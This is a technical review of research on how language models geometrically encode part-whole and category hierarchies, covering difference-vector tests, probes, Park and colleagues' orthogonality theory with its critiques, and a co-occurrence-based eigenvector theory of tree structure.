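| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
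| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Vehicle pairs average 33 on the vehicle direction, compared with 8 to 11 for pairs in general on the overall direction. On the other three directions they average −2 to −1, about the same as random pairs. A direction computed from wings and beaks doesn't work for wheels and engines, as it should if the model used one direction for all parts. Only mammals and birds overlap noticeably, perhaps because both have parts such as legs and tails. Proietti and Lenci concluded that the vectors encode parts of vehicles, parts of mammals and so on, but not a general part-of relation.

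### Other explanations for the class table

The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles. If "car" is the whole in seven of the pairs, then seven of the differences subtract the "car" vector, and the negative of that vector makes up a good deal of the average difference. Another car pair will then align with this average even if the model's vectors contain no information about parts.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the vectors for different words were completely unrelated. After the rescaling, a vector in Llama 2 7B has an average squared length of 4,096, the number of entries in it. If each vehicle appears in about 7.3 pairs, the average of 50 differences has a squared length of about 670. The vehicle in the left-out pair appears in about 6.3 of those 50. The expected score for the left-out pair, on a direction scaled to length one, is then

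$$\frac{(6.3/50)\times 4096}{\sqrt{670}} \approx 20$$

(The published figures imply a direction of length one, because random differences in a space rescaled like this have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ along any such direction.)

About 20 of the 33 could therefore come from repeated words alone. The same calculation gives about 14 for mammals and for buildings and 9 for birds, and parts that recur within a class, such as wings, would raise these numbers. It gives zero for pairs from a different class, which is close to the table's values. The estimate is crude because some words have longer vectors than others and because the researchers averaged the vectors of words that the model splits into several tokens. Still, it suggests that the table is much weaker evidence for separate part-of relations than it first appears.

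Similarity between wholes would add to the effect. "Car" and "truck" have related vectors, so the pairs containing them would tend to align even if each vehicle appeared only once. Proietti and Lenci themselves suggest that the pattern comes mostly from similarity among the wholes.

Countries tend to occupy one region of a vector space and capitals another, so the difference between "France" and "London" points in much the same direction as the difference between "France" and "Paris". To control for this, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, shuffled the second words of the pairs and measured how well the similarity between differences separates true pairs from shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance. Relations between word meanings, a group that includes part-whole pairs, synonyms and antonyms, scored 0.539 in word2vec, a set of static word vectors, and 0.508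 in the token vectors of GPT-2. Grammatical relations such as singular and plural scored 0.851 in word2vec and 0.651 in GPT-2.

Proietti and Lenci compared their part-whole pairs only with random pairs. Shuffling parts within a class, so that the truck is paired with the bicycle's parts, would better test whether the vehicle direction is related to parthood. The test would still be imperfect, because vehicles share many parts and some of the shuffled pairs would be true.

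The mixture of part-whole types seems a less likely explanation, because wheels, legs, roofs and beaks are all components of physical objects and the four classes still have different directions. Mixed types could, however, have lowered the overall results for the 1,742 pairs. They may well have affected an earlier study by Park, Choe and Veitch, who found that part-whole was the only one of 27 word relations without a clear direction. They had just 13 part-whole pairs, of very different types.

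#### Why shared parts are a problem

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect a simple linear relation. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if there are two matrices $L$ and $R$ such that $L\mathbf{e}_x + R\mathbf{e}_y = 0$ when $x$ and $y$ are related, and only then. Doors and cups both have handles, and doors have hinges. The definition makes all three of these sums zero, and therefore also a fourth:

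$$L\mathbf{e}_{\text{hinge}} + R\mathbf{e}_{\text{cup}} = (L\mathbf{e}_{\text{hinge}} + R\mathbf{e}_{\text{door}}) - (L\mathbf{e}_{\text{handle}} + R\mathbf{e}_{\text{door}}) + (L\mathbf{e}_{\text{handle}} + R\mathbf{e}_{\text{cup}}) = 0$$

This definition makes a hinge part of a cup, because it requires any two wholes that share one part to share all their parts. Cars and trucks roughly meet that requirement, but objects in general don't. A single difference vector that held exactly for every part-whole pair would have the same problem.

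The paper's measurements fit this argument. The researchers looked for the matrix that brings related pairs closest to zero while keeping every unrelated pair at a squared length of at least 1. For part-whole pairs, the remaining average squared length, or error, was 1.30 in GloVe word vectors, 1.11 in the language model RoBERTa and 1.17 in its successor ModernBERT. For grammatical relations, it was 0 in all three. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues interpret low errors as a sign that a model encodes the relation linearly. But the errors may depend more on the relations than on the models, because grammatical relations pair each word with roughly one other, and with about 100 pairs and vectors of 300 or more numbers, a matrix with zero error almost always exists.

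### Part-of in hidden states

A search limited to token vectors would miss a relation that the model computes in its layers. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, looked at hidden states. They ran models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each noun. They then trained a probe to classify pairs of nouns from different sentences as whole, part, broader category, narrower category, synonym, opposite or unrelated. The probe has one matrix $W_r$ for each relation $r$ and chooses the relation with the highest score:

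$$z_r = \mathbf{e}_w^\top W_r\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

The look-up memory in the previous section has this form. It is more flexible than a difference vector, and it can represent that doors and cups both have handles without also representing cups as having hinges.

The test pairs shared no words with the training pairs. The researchers scored the probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a relation's pairs that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right. They then subtracted the score of the same probe trained on random vectors. On Llama's hidden states, the difference was 0.27 for pairs whose second noun was the whole and 0.21 for pairs whose second noun was the part. The kind-of relation scored about the same (0.25 and 0.22). Static word vectors reached only 0.14 and 0.12 on part-whole pairs, so token vectors alone seem to understate what a model represents.

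These results are some evidence for a part-of relation that extends to unfamiliar words, but they aren't evidence that it extends to unfamiliar *classes*, because the probe could have trained on the parts of a truck before its test on the parts of a car. Training on vehicles and buildings and testing on animals would test this better. The probe also did badly on reversed pairs. It classified both orders correctly for only 7% of part-whole pairs, compared with 25% of kind-of pairs.

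The main results use the final layer, which may not be the best layer to probe. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested kind-of pairs, synonyms and opposites at every layer of the same Llama model. When the second word was the broader category, their probe's accuracy was 0.75 at the best layer and 0.66 on average. They did not test part-of pairs, but a gain of that size for those pairs would improve the main results without changing the overall conclusion much.

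### Tests of current models

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are from 2023, but Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) tested 17 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*. They replaced words with dictionary definitions so that a model could not rely on "wheel" and "car" often appearing together. Given two definitions, the model chooses one of five labels: broader category, narrower category, opposite, whole or part. It then does the same with the order reversed, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are correct.

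GPT-5.6 Terra had the best F1 on part-whole pairs, 0.18, which rose to 0.20 with five worked examples in the prompt. A small classifier trained on other definitions scored 0.31. The strongest models were much better at the kind-of relation. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, scored 0.72 on it and 0.01 on part-whole pairs. Averaged over all the models, both answers were right for only 3% of part-whole pairs. For another 27%, the two answers agreed on the wrong relation, and about three-quarters of the time that was a kind-of relation, in one direction or the other. Confusing the two relations could cause further mistakes, since categories pass on properties to their members that wholes do not pass on to their parts.

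Models also had trouble with antisymmetry in the kind-of relation. When a model got only one order of a kind-of pair right, it had usually given both orders the same label (68% of the time without examples), as if a bird were also a kind of robin.

GPT-5.6's 0.18 and GPT-4's 69% don't show that models have got worse, because choosing between five relations from definitions is harder than answering yes or no about a wheel and a car. The researchers also allowed GPT-5.6 only a single digit of output, with no reasoning. Some models hardly used the part and whole labels. Luna, for example, chose them for about 2% of its answers. The instructions used the technical terms "holonym" and "meronym", which might be part of the reason. The researchers tried plain descriptions and found no difference, but only in one model, Gemma 4 26B, and only in its accuracy over all relations together. Some of the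 marking is also debatable, because WordNet, the source of the pairs, records species as *members* of their genus, and a model could reasonably call that a kind-of relation.

There is no human score for this task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) tested people on a different task with single words. According to Diera and Scherp, it found that models did much worse than people on nearly every relation.

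Neither of the 2026 studies by Cao and co-workers repeats the questions about wheels and cars. A current model with reasoning turned on would probably get most of them right. The newer results are better evidence about what models can produce in one step, without reasoning. In that setting, the best models are now fairly reliable on the kind-of relation but not on the part-of relation.

Transitivity has received less attention. Proietti and Lenci left it out, and Cao, Yamada and colleagues tested it only for the kind-of relation. They trained their probe on direct links and tested it on chains of two to nine links. On Llama's hidden states, it stayed more than 0.10 above the random-vector probe for chains of up to six links, then declined, and was no better at nine. In an earlier study of BERT, Lin and Ng trained a classifier on data that included indirect pairs, so it did not have to infer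 them. When it recognised both links of a chain, it also recognised the indirect pair about 80% of the time.

A test for the part-of relation would need chains where the relation is transitive, such as carburettor, engine and car, and chains where it is not, such as branch, tree and forest. A single part-of scale could not distinguish the two kinds of chain, because it would rank the items in order in both.

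## Nested categories as orthogonal directions

The kind-of relation has a more precise theory than the part-of relation. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that a change to the hidden state which makes a model more likely to name an animal should not also make it favour mammals over birds. They show that if a model has vectors that meet this requirement, the vector for "mammal" must equal the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it.

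The earlier study by Park, Choe and Veitch examined contrasts between paired words, such as "king" and "queen". Categories need a different treatment because "animal" has no such counterpart.

### Categories as sets of words

In this theory, a category is the set of tokens that name things in it. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One category is below another if its set is a subset of the other's, so "mammal" is below "animal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. Set inclusion is transitive and antisymmetric, so any hierarchy defined this way is a partial order.

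The definition fits the kind-of relation but not the part-of relation, since the words for wheels are not a subset of the words for cars. It could also fit containment, because the names of places in Japan are a subset of the names of places in Asia. However, many of those names span several tokens and so have no unembedding vector.

The theory concerns angles, but the angles between raw unembedding vectors have no fixed meaning. Doubling every unembedding vector along one direction and halving every final hidden state along the same direction would change the angles between unembedding vectors. It would not change the model's output probabilities, because the inner products between hidden states and unembedding vectors would stay the same. Whether two concepts are at right angles therefore depends on which version of the space one chooses.

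Park and colleagues choose the version in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. A speaker can switch from "king" to "queen" or from English to French without doing the other, so the male–female direction should be perpendicular to the English–French direction. They call the inner product in this space the causal inner product. Their estimate of it is whitening, which gives the vectors the same spread in every direction, as in Proietti and Lenci's tests:

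$$\mathbf{g}_t = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{u}_t - \bar{\mathbf{u}})$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average over the vocabulary, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The final hidden state gets the opposite treatment, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{h}$, so that

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_t = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{h}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}}$$

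The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. Whitening therefore changes the angles but not the model's behaviour.

### What moving toward "animal" may change

Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}$ to the hidden state raises the score of token $t$ by $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_t$. The log odds of "dog" against "robin" therefore change by

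$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{dog}} - \mathbf{g}_{\text{robin}})$$

The requirement makes this zero. It applies to every pair of animals and to every pair of things that are not animals, so all the animal words must have one inner product with $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}$ and all other words must have a lower one. Park and colleagues choose the origin of the space so that the lower value is zero, and the length of the vector so that

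$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_t = \begin{cases}\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 & \text{if } t \text{ names an animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Fixing the length matters because the requirement alone gives only a direction, and directions without lengths can't be added or subtracted.

The same equation holds for "mammal", with its own vector and its own set. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how each word scores on the step from "animal" to "mammal":

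| Word | Inner product with $\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}$ |
|---|---|
| A mammal | $\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$ |
| Another animal | $-\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$ |
| Anything else | $0$ |

The step separates mammals from other animals and does nothing to the odds of "rose" against "chair". It is the direction for the contrast between mammals and other animals. Moving toward "animal" must leave that contrast alone, and under the causal inner product this means that the two directions are perpendicular:

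$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

A shorter argument works if the mammal vector is an average of the vectors for mammal words. Every mammal is an animal, so each of those vectors has an inner product of $\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$ with the animal vector, and so does their average. The animal vector has the same inner product with itself, so the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector.

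It is easy to misread the result as saying that "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". In fact the mammal vector contains the whole animal vector, and only the added step is perpendicular. Repeating the argument down a chain gives

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} + (\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}) + (\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}})$$

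with every term at right angles to the others. If a model's vectors had this form, transitivity would come with them, because anything that contains the mammal vector also contains the animal vector. The lengths would show which item is the parent, since each step down makes the vector longer. This is the geometric hypothesis in a strong form.

### Sibling categories

Mammals, birds and fish are siblings because they share a parent. Park and colleagues assume that a model can produce any odds among the three, so it must be able to make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammals against birds. No movement along a single line could do this if all three category vectors were on that line, but if they form a triangle, the model can move toward the fish corner at right angles to the side joining mammals and birds.

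By the same reasoning, a fourth category turns the triangle into a tetrahedron, and $k$ categories form a simplex, a shape with $k$ corners in $k-1$ dimensions. The differences between siblings are also perpendicular to the parent's vector, so the three corners of the triangle of mammals, birds and fish are equally far along the animal direction.

Finding a simplex in a model is weak evidence for the theory. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and a handful of vectors with 2,048 entries each will almost certainly form a simplex whatever they represent. The theory also makes the more demanding prediction that individual words cluster at the corners. In plots for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the words for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles gather near their own corners, with some scatter.

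### Tests on Gemma and Llama 3

For a larger test, the researchers took their categories from WordNet. Each category included the words for everything below it in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. When a category had several parents, they used one.

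The simplest estimate of a category's vector is the average of its word vectors, $\mathbf{m}_c$. The researchers found that words in a category varied a lot in how far they lay along this average, whereas the theory says that they should all lie equally far. They therefore used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that favours directions along which the members of a class differ little:

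$$\mathbf{d}_c = \frac{\Sigma_c^{\dagger}\,\mathbf{m}_c}{\lVert\Sigma_c^{\dagger}\,\mathbf{m}_c\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_c = (\mathbf{d}_c\cdot\mathbf{m}_c)\,\mathbf{d}_c$$

$\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors in the category, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. Most categories have far fewer words than each vector has entries, which makes the covariance hard to estimate, so the researchers pulled their estimate toward a simpler matrix.

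The researchers first checked whether category vectors work for words not used to estimate them. They estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and measured how far the remaining 30% lay along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0.

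The different forms of each word may have made this test easier. If "dogs" and "Dog" are among the training words, then "dog" is not entirely new. Shuffling removes this advantage because it gives each form an unrelated vector. Suppose every word has four forms whose vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.) With simple averages as category vectors, held-out forms from a list of unrelated words would then average about 0.5 on this test. Word forms would therefore explain part of the gap between 1 and 0, but not all of it. Keeping all forms of a word in either the training set or the held-out set would avoid the problem.

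The researchers next tested the theory's central prediction. For nouns in Gemma, the cosine between a category's vector and the step to its child was close to 0, as was the cosine between one step and the next. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. When the researchers centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines for nouns were no longer close to 0.

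They also calculated how adding a parent contrast to the final hidden state would change the output. In each row of the table, the added vector has length one and points from the first parent category to the second.

| Parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in log odds, parent words | Change in log odds, child words |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | mammal → reptile | 5.13 ± 1.17 | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
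| fluid → solid | crystal → food | 9.83 ± 1.11 | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | athlete → player | 14.42 ± 0.95 | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. Moving from "plant" to "animal" multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, it barely changes the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word, but for a single pair, such as "lizard" against "dog", a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by more than three.

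This intervention is limited because, after the final hidden state, the model only takes inner products with the unembedding vectors. The change in log odds is therefore the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. The result shows how the output vectors are arranged, but not that the model uses this arrangement to work out what kind of thing a dog is.

### Nonsense categories

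Critics soon ran the researchers' code on word lists for which the theory should not have worked. One set contained emotions, divided into joy, sadness, anger and so on. Another contained five categories of unrelated things, one of which included a toaster, a penguin and a cactus. The critics also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. In every case, the plots showed much the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals.

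The emotion example is the least convincing of the three. The critics expected words for joy to lie on the negative side of the sadness direction, because the two emotions are opposites, but found them scattered around zero. The theory predicts zero for any word outside a category, and "joy" is not a kind of sadness. The researchers replied that some contexts make words for both emotions more likely, so there is no reason to expect the two directions to be opposite.

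The nonsense categories and the untrained vectors are harder to dismiss, and a small example shows why they work. Take a vocabulary of six tokens whose vectors $\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}, \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{d}, \mathbf{e}, \mathbf{f}$ have length 1 and are all at right angles. Invent a category that contains the first three, and make the first token its child. The parent's vector is the average of its members, and the child's vector is its only member:

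$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}, \qquad \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{p} = \frac{1+1+1}{9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{3} = 0$$

The step from the invented parent to its child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, although the category is meaningless. Each member has the same inner product with the average of all the members. The theory derives this condition from the behaviour of a well-organised model, but here it follows from averaging unrelated vectors. The child's vector is also longer than the parent's (1 against 0.58), as the theory predicts, because the average of unrelated vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves.

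Whitening brings real models closer to the example. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular. This is impossible for Gemma, which has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. But two random vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, which is close enough to perpendicular for the calculation to hold approximately for almost any list of words.

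### Which controls answer the objection

In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues added several controls. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between the random parent and the vector from it to the child was then far from 0, which they took as a sign that the right angles don't arise just because the space has many dimensions.

Nonsense categories would pass this test too. In the six-token example, let the second category be $\mathbf{q} = (\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{f})/3$ and treat it as the parent of $\mathbf{a}$. The inner product $\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{q})$ is $0-\tfrac{1}{3}$, which gives a cosine of −0.5, compared with 0 for the category that contains $\mathbf{a}$. The control therefore distinguishes parents by whether they share words with the child. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also consider the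 contrast largely trivial in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A child and a random parent have an inner product near zero, so the tested inner product is approximately minus the squared length of the random parent's vector, which can't be zero.

Another control shuffles the vectors among the words, which makes every category meaningless but keeps the nesting. Park and colleagues found that the shuffled vectors also gave cosines close to 0. They explain this with the same kind of calculation as in the six-token example, using averages of random vectors. So the critics were right on the main point, that the original measurement could not distinguish a real hierarchy from an arbitrary one.

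The researchers then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 with Gemma's real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, which is a large departure from 0 for vectors with 2,048 entries.

The −0.2 is itself a result of the sampling. Let the parent have $N$ words and the child $n$, and suppose that the words' vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The parent's sampled average overlaps completely with itself but only partly with the child's sample, so the parent has a larger inner product with itself than with the child. For simple averages, the expected cosine works out at about

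$$-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{N/n-0.4}}$$

This is −0.21 for a parent with two and a half times as many words as its child. Real categories avoid the drop if their words' vectors have something in common, because the common part remains no matter which words the sample leaves out. The test therefore shows that Gemma's categories are more than arbitrary lists, in that its vectors for birds resemble each other, as do its vectors for tools.

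It is much less clear that the test shows anything about the levels above. For example, one could group four real but unrelated categories, such as birds, diseases, tools and dances, under an invented parent, with 50 words in each category and 200 in the parent. In this example, a tenth of each word's squared length comes from a component that it shares with the rest of its category, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated. The table gives the expected cosine between a parent and the step from it to the child, again for simple averages.

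| Hierarchy | True parent, all words | Random parent, all words | True parent, separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words at both levels | 0 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Real categories under an invented parent | 0 | −0.45 | −0.03 |

The invented parent does almost as well as a real one on every measurement. If this calculation is roughly right, the results for Gemma show that words in a category are similar, which was already widely accepted. They leave open whether Gemma represents "animal" as a category any more than it does "birds, diseases, tools and dances".

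The intervention results have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues estimated those vectors from all the words in each category and then measured the effect on the same words. Two lists of 150 unrelated words each, with vectors of typical length, would produce a shift of about 5 between them, as large as the shift from "plant" to "animal", and leave the odds within each list unchanged on average. The other two shifts, 9.8 and 14.4, are larger than unrelated lists of 50 or more words should produce (about 9 at most), so they probably reflect what the words have in common.

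Sibling categories provide the better evidence for the upper levels. Without shuffling, siblings in Gemma have similar vectors, in a pattern that follows the WordNet hierarchy. With shuffling, parents and children still have similar vectors because they share words, but siblings' vectors become nearly perpendicular. Mammals and birds share no words in these lists, so shared words can't explain why their vectors are similar. An invented parent of unrelated categories would not produce this similarity.

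This result fits the exact theory less well than it first appears to. Park and colleagues expected sibling categories to have similar vectors because both contain the animal vector. But they also require that moving toward "mammal" not change the odds of "robin" against "rose", since neither is a mammal. Every bird word should then score 0 on the mammal vector, and so should an average of bird words. If the mammal and bird vectors are similar, moving Gemma toward "mammal" will tend to favour "robin" over "rose". That seems a sensible way for a model to behave, but it conflicts with the requirement.

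A stricter test would estimate the animal vector without mammals, then check how far mammal words lie along it. The theory predicts that they lie as far along as birds and fish do. If the parent category were invented, the left-out category would score about 0. A useful baseline for the right angles would be to shuffle real categories among parents while keeping each category's words together. Both tests would need only the published vectors and word lists.

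### Later work

Park and colleagues suggested that this geometry could improve sparse autoencoders, which are meant to extract separate features such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird". The vectors for these categories point in similar directions, which makes them hard to separate. It would be easier to tell apart the vector for "animal" and the differences between it and the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes autoencoders with features at two levels, trained on unembedding vectors. The autoencoders learned no meaningful features from vectors that had not been whitened. This is some support for whitening as a practical step, but it doesn't settle whether the right angles in the whitened space come from the model or from the method.

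*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) treats perpendicular steps and simplices as conditions that an image classifier should satisfy so that its categories can be identified. A classifier can be designed with this geometry whether or not language models develop it on their own.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the natural geometry for a model's representation vectors comes from the output probabilities they produce. Their method, dual steering, changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. They report that it makes interventions more stable and easier to control.

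The original theory covers only the last layer, because it relies on the inner products that turn the final hidden state into output scores. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments on other concepts often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern on average across layers. Parent and child vectors had a cosine of about 0.72, the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent, and the steps from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30. Simple arithmetic may explain the last figure. If a parent's vector is the average of its $k$ children's vectors and the steps are equally long, the average cosine between the steps must be $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.33 for four children.

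Trained vectors may also have this geometry for reasons unrelated to the requirement Park and colleagues start from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* repeats the test with separate 70% samples and finds nearly perpendicular steps in Gemma and in vectors calculated only from how often related words appear together.

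## Tree structure that comes from word co-occurrence

The word "bird" often appears near "animal", and it appears near "fish" more often than near "flower". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart argue that such patterns are enough to make word vectors reproduce a tree of categories, with the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found in Gemma. Their theory also predicts the order in which the main axes of the vectors separate the branches of the tree.

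### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns appear near each other in English Wikipedia. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear together. They measure the association between two words by

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

$M_{ij}$ can range from −2 to 2 and is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that a simplified form of word2vec makes the inner product of any two word vectors as close to $M_{ij}$ as possible, so patterns in the co-occurrence counts also appear in the vectors.

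The theory assumes that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet, so that $M_{ij} = f(\mathrm{dist}(i,j))$, apart from random variation that the theorems leave out. It also assumes that $f$ is positive and falls as the distance grows. To check these assumptions, Nava and Wyart averaged $M_{ij}$ over sampled pairs of nouns at each distance from 0 to 6. The averages fell roughly exponentially, along the curve $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$.

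| Links apart | Example | $f(d)$ | Appear together, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The last column converts the curve back into frequencies for typical nouns at each distance. These pairs may differ a lot from the average. By four links, the association is nearly gone.

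### The two theorems

The theorems concern the matrix whose entries are $f(\mathrm{dist}(i,j))$. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns each word a number, and applying the matrix to the eigenvector multiplies every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector corresponds to an axis of the word vectors, and a word's coordinate on that axis is its number times the square root of the eigenvalue. Axes with large eigenvalues account for most of the arrangement of the words.

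Nava and Wyart prove their results for a tree in which every category has two children, down to a fixed depth. Their first theorem is that the axes can be chosen so that each is either a depth axis or a split axis. On a depth axis, all words at the same depth have the same coordinate. A split axis belongs to one category and puts the two branches below it on opposite sides of zero. Within each branch, the coordinate depends only on depth. The category itself and everything outside it have coordinate zero.

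The proof uses the symmetry of the tree: swapping the two branches below any category leaves every distance the same. Two words at the same depth therefore have the same set of distances to the words at any other depth, so if the numbers assigned to words depend only on depth, they still do after the matrix is applied. For a split axis, a word outside the category is equally far from matching words in the two branches. Those matching words have opposite numbers, so their contributions cancel. The matrix therefore never mixes the two types of axis, or the splits of different categories, and counting the axes shows that there are exactly enough to cover all the words.

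The second theorem gives the order:

- The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth axis on which every word has the same sign. A matrix with only positive entries always has a leading eigenvector like this, and a split axis can't be one.
- The leading axis for each split keeps the whole of one branch on one side and the whole of the other branch on the other.
- The leading axis for a split higher in the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a split lower down.

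The main axes separate broad categories before narrow ones because of how the calculations nest. Each split has a small matrix with one row for each level below it. The matrix for a lower split is the top-left corner of the matrix for a higher one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. The ordering holds whenever every category has the same number of children. Real parts of WordNet are irregular, so they can only match the theory approximately.

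### Seven words

One example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The axis that separates "bird" from "fish" gives them opposite numbers, and its eigenvalue is $f(0)-f(2) = 1.80$. The axis that separates "flower" from "tree" has the same eigenvalue.

The split between plants and animals covers two levels, so its matrix has two rows:

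$$\begin{pmatrix} f(0)-f(2) & \sqrt2\,[f(1)-f(3)] \\ \sqrt2\,[f(1)-f(3)] & f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.80 & 0.74\\ 0.74 & 2.11\end{pmatrix}$$

Its top-left entry is the 1.80 of the finer splits, and its larger eigenvalue is 2.71. A similar calculation with three rows gives the depth axes. The full list is:

| Eigenvalue | What the axis does |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Gives all seven words the same sign |
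| 2.71 | Separates plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Separates flower from tree |
| 1.80 | Separates bird from fish |
| 1.73 | Separates organism from the four most specific words |
| 1.20 | Separates plant, bird and fish from animal, flower and tree |
| 1.06 | Separates plant and animal from the other five words |

The axis with eigenvalue 1.73 runs from general to specific, so word counts also supply a weak version of depth. Its eigenvalue is only 0.07 below those of the two finer splits, and the theorems don't fix the order of these axes. Real counts are noisy, and the standard bound on how far noise can turn an axis depends on the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. The split between plants and animals has a gap of 0.76, so it should survive a fair amount of noise, but noise could easily mix the finer splits with the depth axis.

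### Tests on word vectors and Gemma

For their tests, Nava and Wyart used 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, each matched to one WordNet meaning. They sampled trees of 15 words under each of 21 categories, with up to 5,000 trees per category. For each tree, they compared the $k$ main axes of the actual vectors, $U_k$, with the $k$ main axes that the fitted curve predicts, $V_k$:

$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

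The score is 1 if both sets of axes span the same space and averages $k/15$ if the axes are unrelated. It compares whole sets rather than individual axes because axes with equal eigenvalues, such as the two finer splits above, can rotate into each other.

Word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled across the whole vocabulary. The real arrangement also matched the theory better than a stricter control, which keeps the same 15 vectors in each tree but assigns them to the wrong positions. Seven-word trees allow 144 starting categories, and the real arrangement matched better than the stricter control for most of these categories.

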